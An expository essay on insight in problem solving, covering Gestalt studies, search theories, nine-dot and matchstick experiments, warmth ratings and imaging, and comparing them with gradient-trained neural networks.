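# Insight, search and representational change in gradient-trained systems

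## What insight, search and representation mean

In the psychology of problem solving, insight means solving a problem by coming to see it differently, often suddenly and with a feeling of "aha". Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, first in chimpanzees and people and later with the help of computer programs. Insight is now also a question for neural networks, the systems behind current chatbots and AI mathematicians. They get their abilities from gradient descent, a training procedure that makes many very small corrections. Can these corrections add up to a new way of seeing a problem, and does seeing it in a new way require anything beyond good search?

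A puzzle about tennis introduces most of the terms. A club holds a knockout tournament for 109 players. Players meet in pairs, the loser of each match goes out, and the remaining players pair up again until one is left. How should the club arrange the draw to play as few matches as possible? Simon and Newell used the puzzle in *Human Problem Solving*, their survey of the theory as of 1970, to show how much depends on how a solver sets up a problem.

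The obvious way to find how many matches a knockout tournament with 109 players needs is to write out a draw and count. The first round has 54 matches and one player sits out, which leaves 55 players. The later rounds have 27, 14, 7, 3, 2 and 1 matches, so the total is 108. Another draw might need fewer, but one in which a player sits out until the final also takes 108. There are far too many draws to check them all, and it is hard to see which to try next. The alternative is to count losers instead of matches. Each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players have to be eliminated, so every possible draw takes 108 matches.

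A representation of a problem is a way of encoding it that determines which objects, features, moves and goals count. For the solver who writes out draws, the objects are draws and the moves are changes to the pairings. After totalling a few draws, the solver runs out of promising moves and is at an impasse. Switching to counting losers is a representational change, or restructuring, in which a new encoding replaces the old one and allows different moves, even though the solver has learned no new fact about tennis.

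### The Gestalt psychologists

The idea of restructuring comes from the Gestalt school, a group of psychologists in early twentieth-century Germany who held that people perceive and think in organised wholes. One of them, Wolfgang Kohler, spent the First World War at a research station for apes on Tenerife. In every experiment he described in *The Mentality of Apes* (Kohler, 1925), he blocked the direct way to some food and left a roundabout way open.

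In one of Kohler's experiments, a male chimpanzee named Sultan sat behind bars with two hollow bamboo rods, neither long enough to reach the fruit outside. One rod was thin enough to fit into the end of the other. Sultan tried each rod, then dragged over a box, which didn't help. He pushed one rod along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit, but he couldn't pull the fruit in. Kohler put a finger into the open end of a rod in front of Sultan as a hint, but it had no effect. After more than an hour, Kohler stopped the experiment and left a keeper on watch. By the keeper's account, within five minutes Sultan was playing idly with the rods and happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed one into the other, jumped up and ran to the bars to pull in a banana.

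The next day Sultan went back to pushing one rod with the other, but only for a few seconds before he joined them. Soon he was making a pole out of three rods. Once Kohler gave him a wide tube that happened to have both ends closed. Sultan raised the thin tube to join the two, stopped, turned the wide one round to look at its other end, and dropped both.

Kohler argued against the theory that animals make chance movements and repeat the ones that happen to work. He credited an animal with insight when its solution appeared all at once, fitted the layout of the whole scene, and was carried out in one smooth sequence, often after a pause in which the animal only looked around. When his chimpanzees stacked boxes, they understood that one box should go on top of another, but they got it to stay there mostly by trial and error. He thought that anyone watching could tell the two kinds of behaviour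 apart.

Sultan's joining of the rods is an awkward case for this view, because it began as an accident and only the keeper saw it. Kohler granted the accident but replied that what counts is how the animal goes on from it. His reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it separates producing a new way of seeing from recognising what it is good for, and the word "insight" covers both. Sultan plainly recognised what the new way of seeing was good for, though play and luck had produced it.

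The episode also illustrates four questions to ask about any supposed insight: what the obstacle was, what changed in the representation, what produced the change, and whether the process was more than search. Here, neither rod was long enough, and the animal came to represent the two rods as parts of one longer tool. Idle play, with some luck, produced that change. Whether it was more than search remains open, because play that turns up a useful combination, which the animal then keeps, looks a good deal like trying things and keeping what works.

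Max Wertheimer, another founder of the school, applied the idea to human reasoning. His son Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, described its core as a move from a confused representation that misses the structure of the problem to one in which every part has a clear place. One of Max Wertheimer's examples is a round church window, one metre across. A vertical line as long as the window is high touches it on each side, and semicircles join the two lines at the top and bottom. The problem is to find the area between this outline and the window. The two semicircles would exactly fill the window, so the remaining area is that of a square one metre by one metre. People who know some geometry may instead start by working on the four awkward corners.

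Karl Duncker, a student of both men, showed that a representation also includes what things are for. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) describes an experiment in which Duncker asked people to mount candles on a door and gave them thumbtacks, small pasteboard boxes and other objects. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People had more trouble when the boxes already held the tacks, matches and candles than when the boxes were empty. Duncker called this functional fixedness and concluded that it could double the time a solution takes. Both groups had the same materials, so the difficulty lay in how people encoded a box.

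### Problem solving as search

The Gestalt psychologists described restructuring well but said little about the steps that produce it. Simon and Newell wanted steps precise enough to run on a computer. In their theory, a solver turns a task into a problem space, the set of states that the solver's moves can reach. Each state is what the solver knows at that moment. To solve the problem, the solver chooses a state to work from, chooses a move, and judges whether the result is worth pursuing. This process is a form of search, which means generating candidates and keeping or dropping them by some test.

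They stressed that good search is selective. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them in turn at five a minute would take about a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes T equal to 0 with 1 to carry, then move each time to the column with the fewest unknowns. This settles six letters without guessing and leaves only 6, 3 and 2 to assign to N, B and O.

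Simon and Newell admitted that their answers about where the problem space comes from were "fragmentary and conjectural". They listed six likely sources of information, including the instructions, experience with similar tasks, and things learned during the attempt that suggest changing the space. That last source matters most for insight, but they had no direct evidence that people use it. They also resisted the suggestion that the real work is over once a solver has the right space. A person who has just solved one chess problem already has a suitable space for the next, but the next problem is still hard.

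The theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems has long lacked an account of where problem spaces and search strategies come from. Ohlsson (2012) described search through a problem space as still the centrepiece of that theory, but called it "seriously incomplete" without such an account.

### Gradient descent, and two ways of being stuck

The simplest way to guide a search is to test whether each step gets closer to the goal. Someone looking for the top of a hill, for example, can keep going up. Gradient descent follows nearly the same rule in the opposite direction, adjusting a neural network's weights to lower its loss.

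A network consists of many simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on examples and measures the error in its outputs. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest, and repeats the process. Imagine a network with one weight, whose error is the square of that weight's distance from 3. At a weight of 0, the error is 9, and a tiny increase in the weight reduces the error by about six times that increase, so the slope has a size of 6. If each step is a tenth of the slope's size, the weight moves to 0.6 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 1.08 and the error to about 3.7. The weight moves towards 3 even though the procedure uses only the slope at the current weight to choose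 each step.

Training a network with many weights is like walking downhill in fog, guided only by the slope underfoot. The walker may end up in a hollow, or local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though a distant setting would be better. The walker may also reach a plateau, where the ground is nearly level, so the steps shrink and progress almost stops. Plateaus often lie near a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass, so some direction still leads down. The two are hard to tell apart during training because the error stops falling, or nearly stops, in both. With plain downhill steps, a network can eventually leave a plateau but not a local minimum.

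People say of a puzzled person and of a badly trained network alike that they are "stuck in a local optimum". The phrase means different things. For a solver, the landscape consists of attempts at one problem. An animal that only ever moves closer to its food will come to a halt at the bars, because every step round them leads away at first. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the moves and the progress test, and both belong to the representation. Change the representation and the dead end may disappear. (Kohler's chimpanzees took simple detours like this without trouble.)

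Each point in weight space is a whole network, with its own way of encoding every problem it might be given, so a step from one point to another can change the representation. A network in a local minimum is therefore stuck at a particular encoding, whereas a solver at an impasse is stuck searching within one.

An impasse in solving a problem and getting stuck during gradient descent can easily occur separately. A finished language model may try the same failed approach ten times in a row, but its weights are no longer changing, so there is no gradient descent under way. A network caught in a poor local minimum may give fluent wrong answers without anything resembling an impasse. The remedies also differ, since a fresh start on the problem may free the language model from its impasse, while the network in a poor minimum needs a different kind of further training or new starting weights.

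### Where a trained system can change its representation

Representational change happens most slowly during training. As the weights shift, the network may start encoding its inputs with features it did not use before, and it then uses the new encoding for every later problem.

Much quicker changes happen during a single run. The weights stay fixed, but the internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output, depends on everything it has read so far. *Insight, interactivity and materiality* (Vallée-Tourangeau, 2014) quotes a riddle that asks what can carry off big logs and yet leave a little nail where it lies. A river can, and the solver sees this after thinking about density instead of weight. A language model could make that switch halfway through the riddle. If it writes out its reasoning, the text becomes part of its input, so a line such as "count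 the losers instead" affects all later computation. The switch is not stored in the network's weights when the run ends.

The third place is outside the network. Engineers can wrap a model in a search program that requests many candidates, checks them with a verifier (a procedure that tests whether an answer is correct), stores the best and returns them to the model to improve. The store may then preserve a new encoding, as a definition or a piece of code, that no single run would have kept. It is then an open question which part of the system, if any, had the insight.

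Something similar is true of people. Vallée-Tourangeau criticizes psychologists for assuming by default that restructuring happens inside the head, and he went back to data that Fleck and Weisberg published in 2013. Of the people working on puzzles with objects to handle, 67% restructured the problem, compared with 18% on puzzles without objects. There were only five puzzles and they differed in other ways, so the objects may not explain the whole difference. Even so, sliding coins around a table helps a person in some of the ways that writing out its reasoning helps a model, because both keep the last idea available to build on.

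### Does insight need special machinery?

One answer is that insight is a distinct kind of process. Michael Wertheimer held the strongest version, that understanding and insight are in principle beyond any computer, and that any a program seems to have belong to its programmer. This argument had some force against programs written by hand, but it has less against a trained network, because nobody writes the network's encodings. A defender could still say that the network's connections are blind and involve no grasp of meaning, but that objection no longer concerns which problems a machine can solve. Better evidence for a special process would be a factor that helps or harms insight without affecting ordinary search, or solutions that appear without measurable progress toward them beforehand. In machines, it would be systems that still fail on insight problems as their search widens, even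 when they also search over encodings, until someone adds something other than more search.

Another answer is that insight is search over representations, where the candidates are ways of encoding the problem. Simon and Newell pointed to programs that already built their own problem spaces, including one that read the rules of a card or board game and then played it legally, if not well. If this answer is right, solvers should show signs of having tried and discarded encodings, and a hint that rules out some encodings should save time. Problems that are hard for people should also be hard for a program that generates and tests encodings. But a problem can be encoded in endless ways, so the search could take too long unless the solver can recognize a promising encoding before it has solved the problem. A formal account of this search has to supply a test for promising encodings, and a theory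 of impasse has to explain what starts the search.

On the deflationary view, insight is ordinary search that happens to feel sudden. Simon and Newell also left room for this, noting that knowledge can grow step by step and still end in a feeling of sudden insight. Steady but hidden progress, all within the original encoding, would be evidence for this view. The tennis puzzle is a hard case for it, because adding up the matches in a draw, however often, doesn't produce the argument from losers. But a solver who keeps getting 108 has learned something from the old search, and may well start to wonder why the total is always the same.

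Wiley and Danek (2024), in *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving*, distinguish research that defines insight by restructuring from research that defines it by the "aha" feeling. Ormerod and Ross (2024), in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, describe a recent drift towards the feeling. For machines, only restructuring is much use as a definition. A sudden jump in a network's test scores can't stand in for the feeling, because a score that counts only fully correct answers can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly.

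Gradient descent does not fit neatly into any of the three answers. It computes one direction and adjusts the network's weights that way, rather than generating rival encodings and choosing among them. If training alone gives a network a new and better encoding, that would be evidence against needing special machinery. But it would not quite be search over representations either, unless "search" is defined to include any process that improves on its starting point.

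## The nine-dot problem: how people get stuck and get free

The nine-dot problem is a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1930 to study how people get stuck. Nine dots form a square of three rows and three columns. The task is to draw four straight lines through all nine dots without lifting the pen or retracing a line. The puzzle is harder than it looks. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, put the usual success rate after ten minutes at under 5%.

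With the dots numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, one solution starts at dot 1, runs through 2 and 3, and continues one gap past 3. The second line slopes down to the left from there, through 6 and 8, and ends one gap below 7. The third goes straight up through 7 and 4 to 1, and the fourth slopes down through 5 to 9. The first two of the three turns are at points where there is no dot.

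The solution takes four strokes and no special knowledge, so it is odd that hardly anyone finds it. The Gestalt explanation was that people see the dots as a square and stay inside it. That may be right about how people encode the problem, but it doesn't explain how some of them come to draw outside the square. Two newer theories try to explain this, one by describing how encodings change and the other by describing how people search.

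### Representational change theory

Ohlsson started from a paradox. A person who eventually solves a puzzle was able to solve it all along, yet still got stuck. Ohlsson asked why this happens and how people get unstuck.

His answer is representational change theory. It holds that when people read a problem, they automatically recall things that seem relevant. These memories determine how they group the parts, which moves they think of and what they would accept as a solution. In an insight problem, the memories are misleading, and the resulting problem space contains no solution. Attempts fail until the solver reaches an impasse. Continued failure then changes how the solver encodes the problem, without any deliberate decision, and the new encoding brings other memories to mind. If the solution is now only a few steps away, the solver finds it quickly.

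Ohlsson and his colleagues described several ways an encoding can change. A solver can relax a constraint by dropping an assumed rule about what is allowed. For example, someone who has to get through a locked door in an emergency may stop looking for a key and look for an axe. A solver can also split a chunk, a familiar pattern that people see as one unit. Or the solver can re-encode an element, as Duncker's subjects did when they came to see a box of tacks as a shelf.

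Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, tested the first two with false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Moving one stick makes each sum true, so the only hard part is thinking of the move. Twenty students in Hamburg had five minutes for each problem, and later worked on a second set of the same types.

| False sum | Solution | What the solver has to accept | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
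|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers can change | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A plus sign can change too | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | A sum can have two equals signs | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X can come apart | 140 s | 42 s |

Knoblich and colleagues had predicted the order of the first three, because they expected a rule about the shape of a whole equation to be harder to give up than a rule about one sign, and a rule about one sign to be harder to give up than a rule about one number. They also predicted that splitting an X would be harder than splitting VII, because the parts of VII are themselves numerals, while half an X means nothing. The share of students who solved each type followed the same pattern. The median time for the double equals sign was the time limit, so at least half the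 students never found the answer. On the X problem, 75% succeeded in the first set and 90% in the second. The order of times was the same for another 38 people who worked on new examples.

The fall in times on the second set is weaker evidence than it looks for Knoblich and colleagues' conclusion that a constraint, once relaxed, stays relaxed. They told the students the answer whenever time ran out, so anyone who remembered the trick could reuse it on the second double-equals problem, IV = IV + IV, in ten seconds.

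*Psychological Research on Insight Problem Solving*, by Öllinger and Knoblich, describes a later experiment that gives better support by tracking people's eye movements. People working on matchstick sums at first looked mostly at the numbers and largely ignored the signs. On the harder types, they stared at one spot for longer, as one would expect at an impasse. Those who eventually succeeded gradually looked more at the signs and at the X. The same review describes patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe who did better than healthy people on the double-equals problems. If that region helps keep assumed rules in force, damage to it would make those rules easier to drop, though the patients' success is only indirect evidence for that.

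### Searching for enough progress

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle offered a rival account in 2001, in which people get stuck because of how they choose their moves. Solvers prefer the line that crosses off the most dots. They also check whether it crosses off at least the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. When no line they can think of meets that target, they start to consider other kinds of line. Kershaw and Ohlsson, in *Training for Insight*, add that in this account people differ in how far they look ahead, from one line to at most four.

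Suppose someone looks only one line ahead. With nine dots and four lines, the target is 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top row covers dots 1, 2 and 3, which exceeds the target. Six dots and three lines remain, so the target drops to two. A line down the right-hand side meets it by covering 6 and 9. Four dots and two lines remain, so the target is still two, and a line along the bottom meets it by covering 8 and 7. The last line has to start at 7, and no straight line from there goes through both remaining dots, 4 and 5.

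The solver has met the target three times in a row and learns only at the last line that the plan could not work. Starting with a different row gives the same result. The lines of the correct solution take three, two, two and two dots, which is no more progress than the failed plan makes through the third line, so a solver judging by progress has no reason to prefer it up to that point. A person who could look four lines ahead would see before drawing anything that no solution stays inside the square.

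If this is right, failing early should help. MacGregor and colleagues tested the idea by giving people the first line. *Modelling insight*, by Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, reports that more people solved the puzzle when that line stayed inside the square than when it ran outside, even though a line running outside shows that such lines are allowed. Earlier failure may explain the result. After a diagonal from corner to corner, the next line can still cover two more dots, but the third can cover only one, so trouble appears a line sooner.

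Ormerod and colleagues took this further by asking people to cross off the nine dots with only three lines. This is possible because printed dots have some width, so long, slightly slanted lines can pass through each row and meet far outside the square. After the first line, six dots remain for two lines, so the next line must cross off three, which no line inside the square can do. Of the 69 people who began with this version, 35% solved it, compared with 12% of the 67 who began with the four-line version. Yet the three-line solution breaks at least as many assumed rules, since it requires turns on empty paper and very sharp angles. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes all of the difficulty to assumed rules.

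Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Three lines go naturally with three rows, so the instruction itself may have stopped people from seeing a square. They reply that most attempts still stayed within the dots, which weakens the objection but doesn't quite remove it.

### Why telling people the trick hardly helps

In 1981, Weisberg and Alba gave people a hint to draw lines outside the imaginary square around the dots, and people did so but were still stuck. By Kershaw and Ohlsson's account, the hint worked only together with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the starting point or the first line. This suggests that the square is not the only obstacle.

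Other hints did no better. In *When insight just won't come* (2001), Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor shaded in the shape of the solution, which made almost no difference. Combining the shading with an instruction to go beyond the square improved performance only slightly. Even people who had solved the puzzle before could get stuck: Ormerod and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which sixteen of forty such people couldn't solve it again in two thirty-second attempts. Thirteen of the sixteen did draw outside the dots. Those thirteen seem to have remembered the insight without being able to use it.

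These results count against the view that insight is one missing idea. Kershaw and Ohlsson suggested that people are willing to draw a line past the last dot but want to make their turns on dots. On a related puzzle, 19 of 30 people succeeded after practice that included making turns on empty paper, compared with 11 of 30 people who had no practice. A reluctance to turn on empty paper would explain why telling people they may leave the square helps so little.

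The same kind of practice helped much less on the nine-dot problem itself. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne argued that the puzzle has several obstacles, so removing any one of them should help only a little. Of the 80 people who practised making turns on empty paper, 12 solved the puzzle, compared with 1 of the 80 who practised turning on dots. Of the 60 who learned the shape of the solution, 7 solved it, compared with 1 of the 60 who learned an irrelevant shape. When the experimenters combined both kinds of training, explained their purpose and gave feedback, 40% solved the puzzle. In 2004 Kershaw and Ohlsson named four obstacles: the square the dots appear to form, the reluctance to turn anywhere except on a dot, the unfamiliar shape of the solution and the large number of lines one could draw.

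Forty per cent is still remarkably low, given that the experimenters had shown these people the right shape and told them to go outside the dots and turn in empty space. Of the 30 who got the nine-dot problem, 12 never drew a line outside the dots. In another version, Kershaw and colleagues shifted the top row one place to the right, which breaks up the square but keeps the shape of the solution. Only 2 of 30 trained people stayed inside the dots in that version. So the Gestalt psychologists were right that the square holds people back, often even when they know to go outside it, though they were wrong if they thought it was the only difficulty.

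### Combining the two theories

In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich combined the two theories. They argued that the first problem space is too narrow to contain the solution, but that once people allow lines to end anywhere, the space becomes far too wide to search. Solvers therefore need to change how they encode the problem and then find a good way to narrow the search again.

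Öllinger and colleagues gave 136 people ten minutes with the puzzle. One group saw plain dots. A second saw dots containing small arrows that followed the path of the solution, and a third also had arrows marking the dot where three lines meet. The last group had all of this plus two faint extra dots at the turning points outside the square. The odds ratios they report imply that about 4 of 34 people solved the plain version, 9 of 34 the second, 15 of 34 the third and 27 of 33 the last.

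Among people who drew at least one line outside the square, half of those with plain dots went on to solve the puzzle, compared with over 90% of those with arrows. This fits the idea that people still face a second obstacle once they go outside the square, but it is not a very strong test. Judging from the statistics, only about eight people with plain dots drew a line outside, and the arrows practically trace the answer.

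A different matchstick puzzle separates the two obstacles better. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* gave each of 168 people a hint that narrowed the first search, a hint towards the new encoding, both hints or neither. Either hint alone did little, but the two together clearly raised the number of solutions.

Which theory matters more seems to depend on the puzzle. Öllinger and Knoblich describe a test with matchstick sums that take two moves. To fix VI = IV + VI, for example, solvers first turn IV into VI, which makes the two sides differ by six instead of four, and then turn the plus sign into an equals sign. It made no difference whether the first move brought the sides closer together or further apart, although people who climb steadily towards a goal should find it harder to move away from it. The need for a new encoding made a large difference. But results from a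 sliding puzzle about getting a taxi out of a crowded car park supported both theories. Every successful solver hit an impasse before making the crucial move, and those who planned further ahead finished sooner. Ormerod, from the other camp, has also accepted that wrong constraints play a part alongside the search for progress.

### Where the new idea comes from

Neither theory explains where a stuck solver looks next. Once a line may end anywhere on the paper, the solver has unlimited lines to try. Ormerod and colleagues propose that people look first at their own failed attempts. Suppose one attempt begins with the top row and the right-hand column, and another with the top row and a diagonal. Each covers five dots with two lines. Comparing them shows that the angle between lines can vary, and so can the distance a line travels from one dot to the next, which is about 1.4 times as long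 on the diagonal. Someone who notices that length can vary may then try a line longer than the row of dots.

They tested this by spacing the dots unevenly, which made differences in length easy to see. Across both versions of the puzzle, people solved 36% of the problems with uneven spacing and 25% of those without it. The difference is modest, and uneven spacing also makes the arrangement less square, so the result can't establish where the ideas come from.

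A computer model by Ormerod and colleagues shows that the proposal can at least work. The model picks the lines that cross off the most dots and checks them against the progress target. When it finds no adequate line, it compares the lines it has already drawn, extracts properties such as their lengths, and uses these to extend a line beyond the dots. Like people, it rarely solves the problem, succeeding in under 5% of runs. It easily solves a thirteen-dot version, in which every turn can be made on a dot.

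The model is a small case of search over representations. When it fails, it widens what counts as a move by deriving new moves from its old ones, without any special faculty of insight. Its success is limited evidence about people because the programmers set its first encoding by hand and chose which properties of a line it could notice. Knowing which properties are worth noticing may be most of the difficulty in finding a new encoding, and the program never had to work that out. Ohlsson's unconscious loosening could also be part of the human process. The nine-dot results don't require anything more than a search that can change the encoding. Finding out whether the feeling of "aha" marks a separate process would take other experiments.

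### Fixation, hints and breaks

People can also hold on to one approach without being stuck. The standard demonstration is a set of water-jar problems that Luchins published in 1942. In one problem, people have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. They can fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the first jug once and the smallest twice. Luchins let people solve several problems with this recipe, then gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The recipe still works, but it is much simpler to fill the first jug and pour off 3. People who had practiced the recipe kept using it, while those who hadn't almost always used the shorter method.

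Psychologists call this fixation, or a mental set. In a sense the practised solvers did nothing wrong, since they got the right answer every time. Fixation hurt them when Luchins set a problem that the recipe couldn't solve. In one comparison, 58% of schoolchildren failed it under ordinary conditions, and 97% failed under time pressure with a warning that the results would affect their grades. The reminder "Don't be blind" led more than half of the practised group to use the simplest method on the remaining problems.

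Luchins's results support the first step in Ohlsson's theory, because a few minutes of successful practice was enough to make people see the next problem in a misleading way. A new encoding gained through insight can also become a habit with practice. Öllinger and Knoblich report that people who had repeatedly solved matchstick sums by changing the signs then had trouble with ordinary ones, which require changing only a number. After a series of problems that required splitting an X, hardly anyone could solve the double-equals problem.

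Hints often fail on the nine-dot problem, but even a slight hint can help with another puzzle, Duncker's radiation problem. Duncker asked how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough would also harm the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim weaker rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In 2003, Grant and Spivey showed people a diagram of the problem. More people solved it when the outline of the skin pulsed faintly than when the tumour pulsed or nothing moved. The pulsing skin didn't give the answer away, but it drew their eyes to where the rays have to enter separately.

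Putting a problem aside for a while, which psychologists call incubation, also tends to help. A 2009 meta-analysis by Sio and Ormerod found an overall benefit. The benefit was smaller for insight puzzles than for tasks that require many different ideas, and larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break. In a sleep study that Öllinger and Knoblich describe, people practised a number task with a hidden shortcut. Those who then slept for eight hours found the shortcut much more often than those who stayed awake.

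A break could help because the mind keeps working on the problem, or because the wrong idea fades. Smith and Beda, in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, found evidence for a version of the second explanation. They gave people misleading clues in a particular setting and later had them retry the problems they had failed to solve. People solved more of these after a delay, and the gain was larger when they retried them in a new setting. The old setting apparently kept reminding them of the wrong idea. This is also a reason to ask what happens when a language model starts again without the text of its failed attempts.

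## Warmth ratings and magic tricks: is insight a separate process?

Someone who searches by checking whether each move gets closer to the goal should notice the answer getting nearer, as in the children's game of "getting warmer". If insight is a different process, its solutions should come without this sense of getting closer. In the 1980s the psychologist Janet Metcalfe tested this by asking people how close they felt to a solution as they worked.

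In 1986 Metcalfe had people rate their "warmth" every ten seconds on a ten-point scale. Before 78% of correct answers, the ratings rose by no more than one point. They tended to climb before wrong answers, so rising warmth on these puzzles was a sign of error. But she had used only insight puzzles and anagrams, and flat ratings might have been normal for any problem. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) added noninsight problems for comparison.

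### Rating the distance to an answer

One of Metcalfe and Wiebe's insight puzzles is to work out when water lilies cover half of a lake, if they double in area every day and cover all of it on day 60. The answer, day 59, is obvious to anyone who works back from the end. For comparison, they used multistep puzzles in one experiment and school algebra, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9, in another. Every 15 seconds, people heard a click and marked a point on a short line running from cold to hot. Many people solved too few problems, or solved them too fast to leave any ratings, so the results come from 19 people in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

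During the last minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings rose gradually on the algebra problems and hardly moved on the insight puzzles, but the difference was far from consistent. For each person, Metcalfe and Wiebe measured how consistently warmth rose more on the routine problems than on the insight puzzles, using a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than the reverse. The averages were about 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.35 or slightly less in the second. At 0.35, a solved algebra problem has a steeper rise than a solved insight puzzle from the same person about two times in three.

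People were also bad at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems by how likely they were to solve them. The ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with their later success in algebra, but only 0.08 on insight puzzles, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. People did not know their own chances, even though the whole group's success rates on the insight puzzles had a correlation of 0.77 with an individual's results.

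Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed using flat warmth ratings to define insight. That would solve a problem, since they admitted that their criterion for an insight puzzle was "not well defined". But it would also make the argument circular, because flat ratings can't be evidence about insight if they define it. They had already dropped some puzzles that earlier participants described as a grind, which biased the selection toward puzzles with flat ratings.

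A more basic difficulty is that the puzzles were chosen to need little work beyond one key idea. A problem with only one step has no halfway point where a solver could feel warm, whatever process supplies the step. Algebra has several visible steps, so the ratings may reflect the number of steps rather than the kind of thinking.

One way around this is to compare problems of the same type, solved with and without an "aha". Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018) did so in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, using remote associates, word puzzles in which the solver has to find a word that goes with three others. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". Warmth ratings rose more abruptly when people reported an aha.

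Magic tricks gave a different result. They suit this research because the magician deliberately gives viewers a false picture of what is happening, which they have to drop to see how the trick works. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, a professional magician makes a ketchup bottle disappear in a bag and pushes one matchstick through another. Fewer than 10% of viewers work out such a trick after one showing. Metcalfe returned to the question in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), for which she, Hedne and Norman showed 51 people 32 tricks lasting 15 seconds each. People were more often right, and more confident, when they said a solution had come by insight, but their warmth ratings did not differ from those for other solutions.

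### Jumps, slopes and averages

Warmth ratings record what people believe about their progress. To find out when the encoding itself changes, psychologists have tracked which parts of a problem people treat as important. Their results disagree. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Cushen and Wiley that used a puzzle about turning a triangle of circles upside down. People repeatedly rated how much each circle mattered, and 68% of the rating patterns showed a sudden change. In a study of magic tricks, Danek and colleagues classed only 14% of correct solutions as sudden and 10% as gradual. In most of the others, the ratings stayed flat, fell or zigzagged.

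Bilalić and colleagues recorded eye movements instead. They gave 61 people VI = VI + VI, a matchstick sum of the double-equals type. Looking more at the plus sign should show that a solver is giving up the idea that only numbers can change. Because some people took much longer than others, the researchers divided each person's time into ten equal phases. At first everyone looked mostly at the numbers. From about the sixth phase, people who went on to solve the problem spent more and more time looking at the plus sign, while the others did not.

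An average can rise gradually even when each person in it changes suddenly, so that pattern may not be evidence of gradual restructuring. Suppose ten people each spend 10% of their time on the plus sign until they suddenly realise that it can change, and 60% from then on. If one person realises this in the first phase, another in the second, and so on, the average rises in a straight line from 15% to 60%.

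Dividing each attempt into phases can cause a similar distortion. A solver who studies the plus sign for the last 30 seconds of a one-minute attempt appears interested in it for half the time, while one who does the same in a five-minute attempt appears to notice it only in the last phase. Bilalić and colleagues checked for this by counting back from the solution in five-second steps, and still found a gradual rise.

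They also looked individually at the 26 people who had solved the problem without a hint. Independent raters judged that 54% had shifted their attention gradually and 27% suddenly, and couldn't classify the rest. So averaging across people does not explain the whole slope.

But even an individual's curve can be interpreted in more than one way. In a five-minute attempt, each phase lasts 30 seconds, which is long enough for a series of ordinary thoughts to look like a jump. A gradual curve may also contain a jump, followed by a search for what to do with the plus sign. Bilalić and colleagues lean towards this second possibility, and the responses to their hints support it. After five minutes, they told everyone who was still stuck that the signs could change too, and only two people found the answer in the next 20 seconds.

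In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) asked which statistical methods could detect a jump. They kept the same puzzle and the ten phases, but simulated eye movements in which solvers turned to the plus sign just before answering. A standard analysis, which fits a straight trend, spread the jump over the whole attempt. When the trend was allowed to curve, the estimated rise still began too early. Change-point analysis, which estimates when one trend gives way to another, placed the change around the ninth phase, close to the simulated jump.

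This is a good argument for change-point analysis, but it can't show that people's encodings change abruptly. Graf and colleagues concluded that restructuring "leaves a discernible trace of suddenness", but simulated data can't support that conclusion, especially as the real recordings had been gradual on average. The method also requires the analyst to decide in advance how many changes to look for, so a change point is convincing only if a model with a jump fits the data better than one with a slope.

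### What changes in the brain

Researchers can use brain imaging to observe a change of encoding without asking the solver about it. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, scanned 31 people as they looked at Mooney images, photographs of objects reduced to patches of pure black and white. The patches look meaningless until the viewer suddenly sees a snail or a doorknob. After each identification, people rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it had felt, and the researchers added the three ratings together to measure insight.

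They then compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the image appeared with the pattern at the moment of solution. In two of the six visual regions they examined, the pattern changed more when people reported a stronger insight. To test whether the new patterns were also more meaningful, the researchers used two neural networks, AlexNet (trained to recognise images) and Word2Vec (trained on large amounts of text), to measure how alike any two objects are. The similarities between people's brain patterns for different objects matched those in the networks better after the solution than before, and the improvement was greater for stronger insights.

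Five days later, the odds that people remembered an object were about twice as high if they had identified it with strong rather than weak insight. This advantage was associated with larger changes in the visual regions and with activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories.

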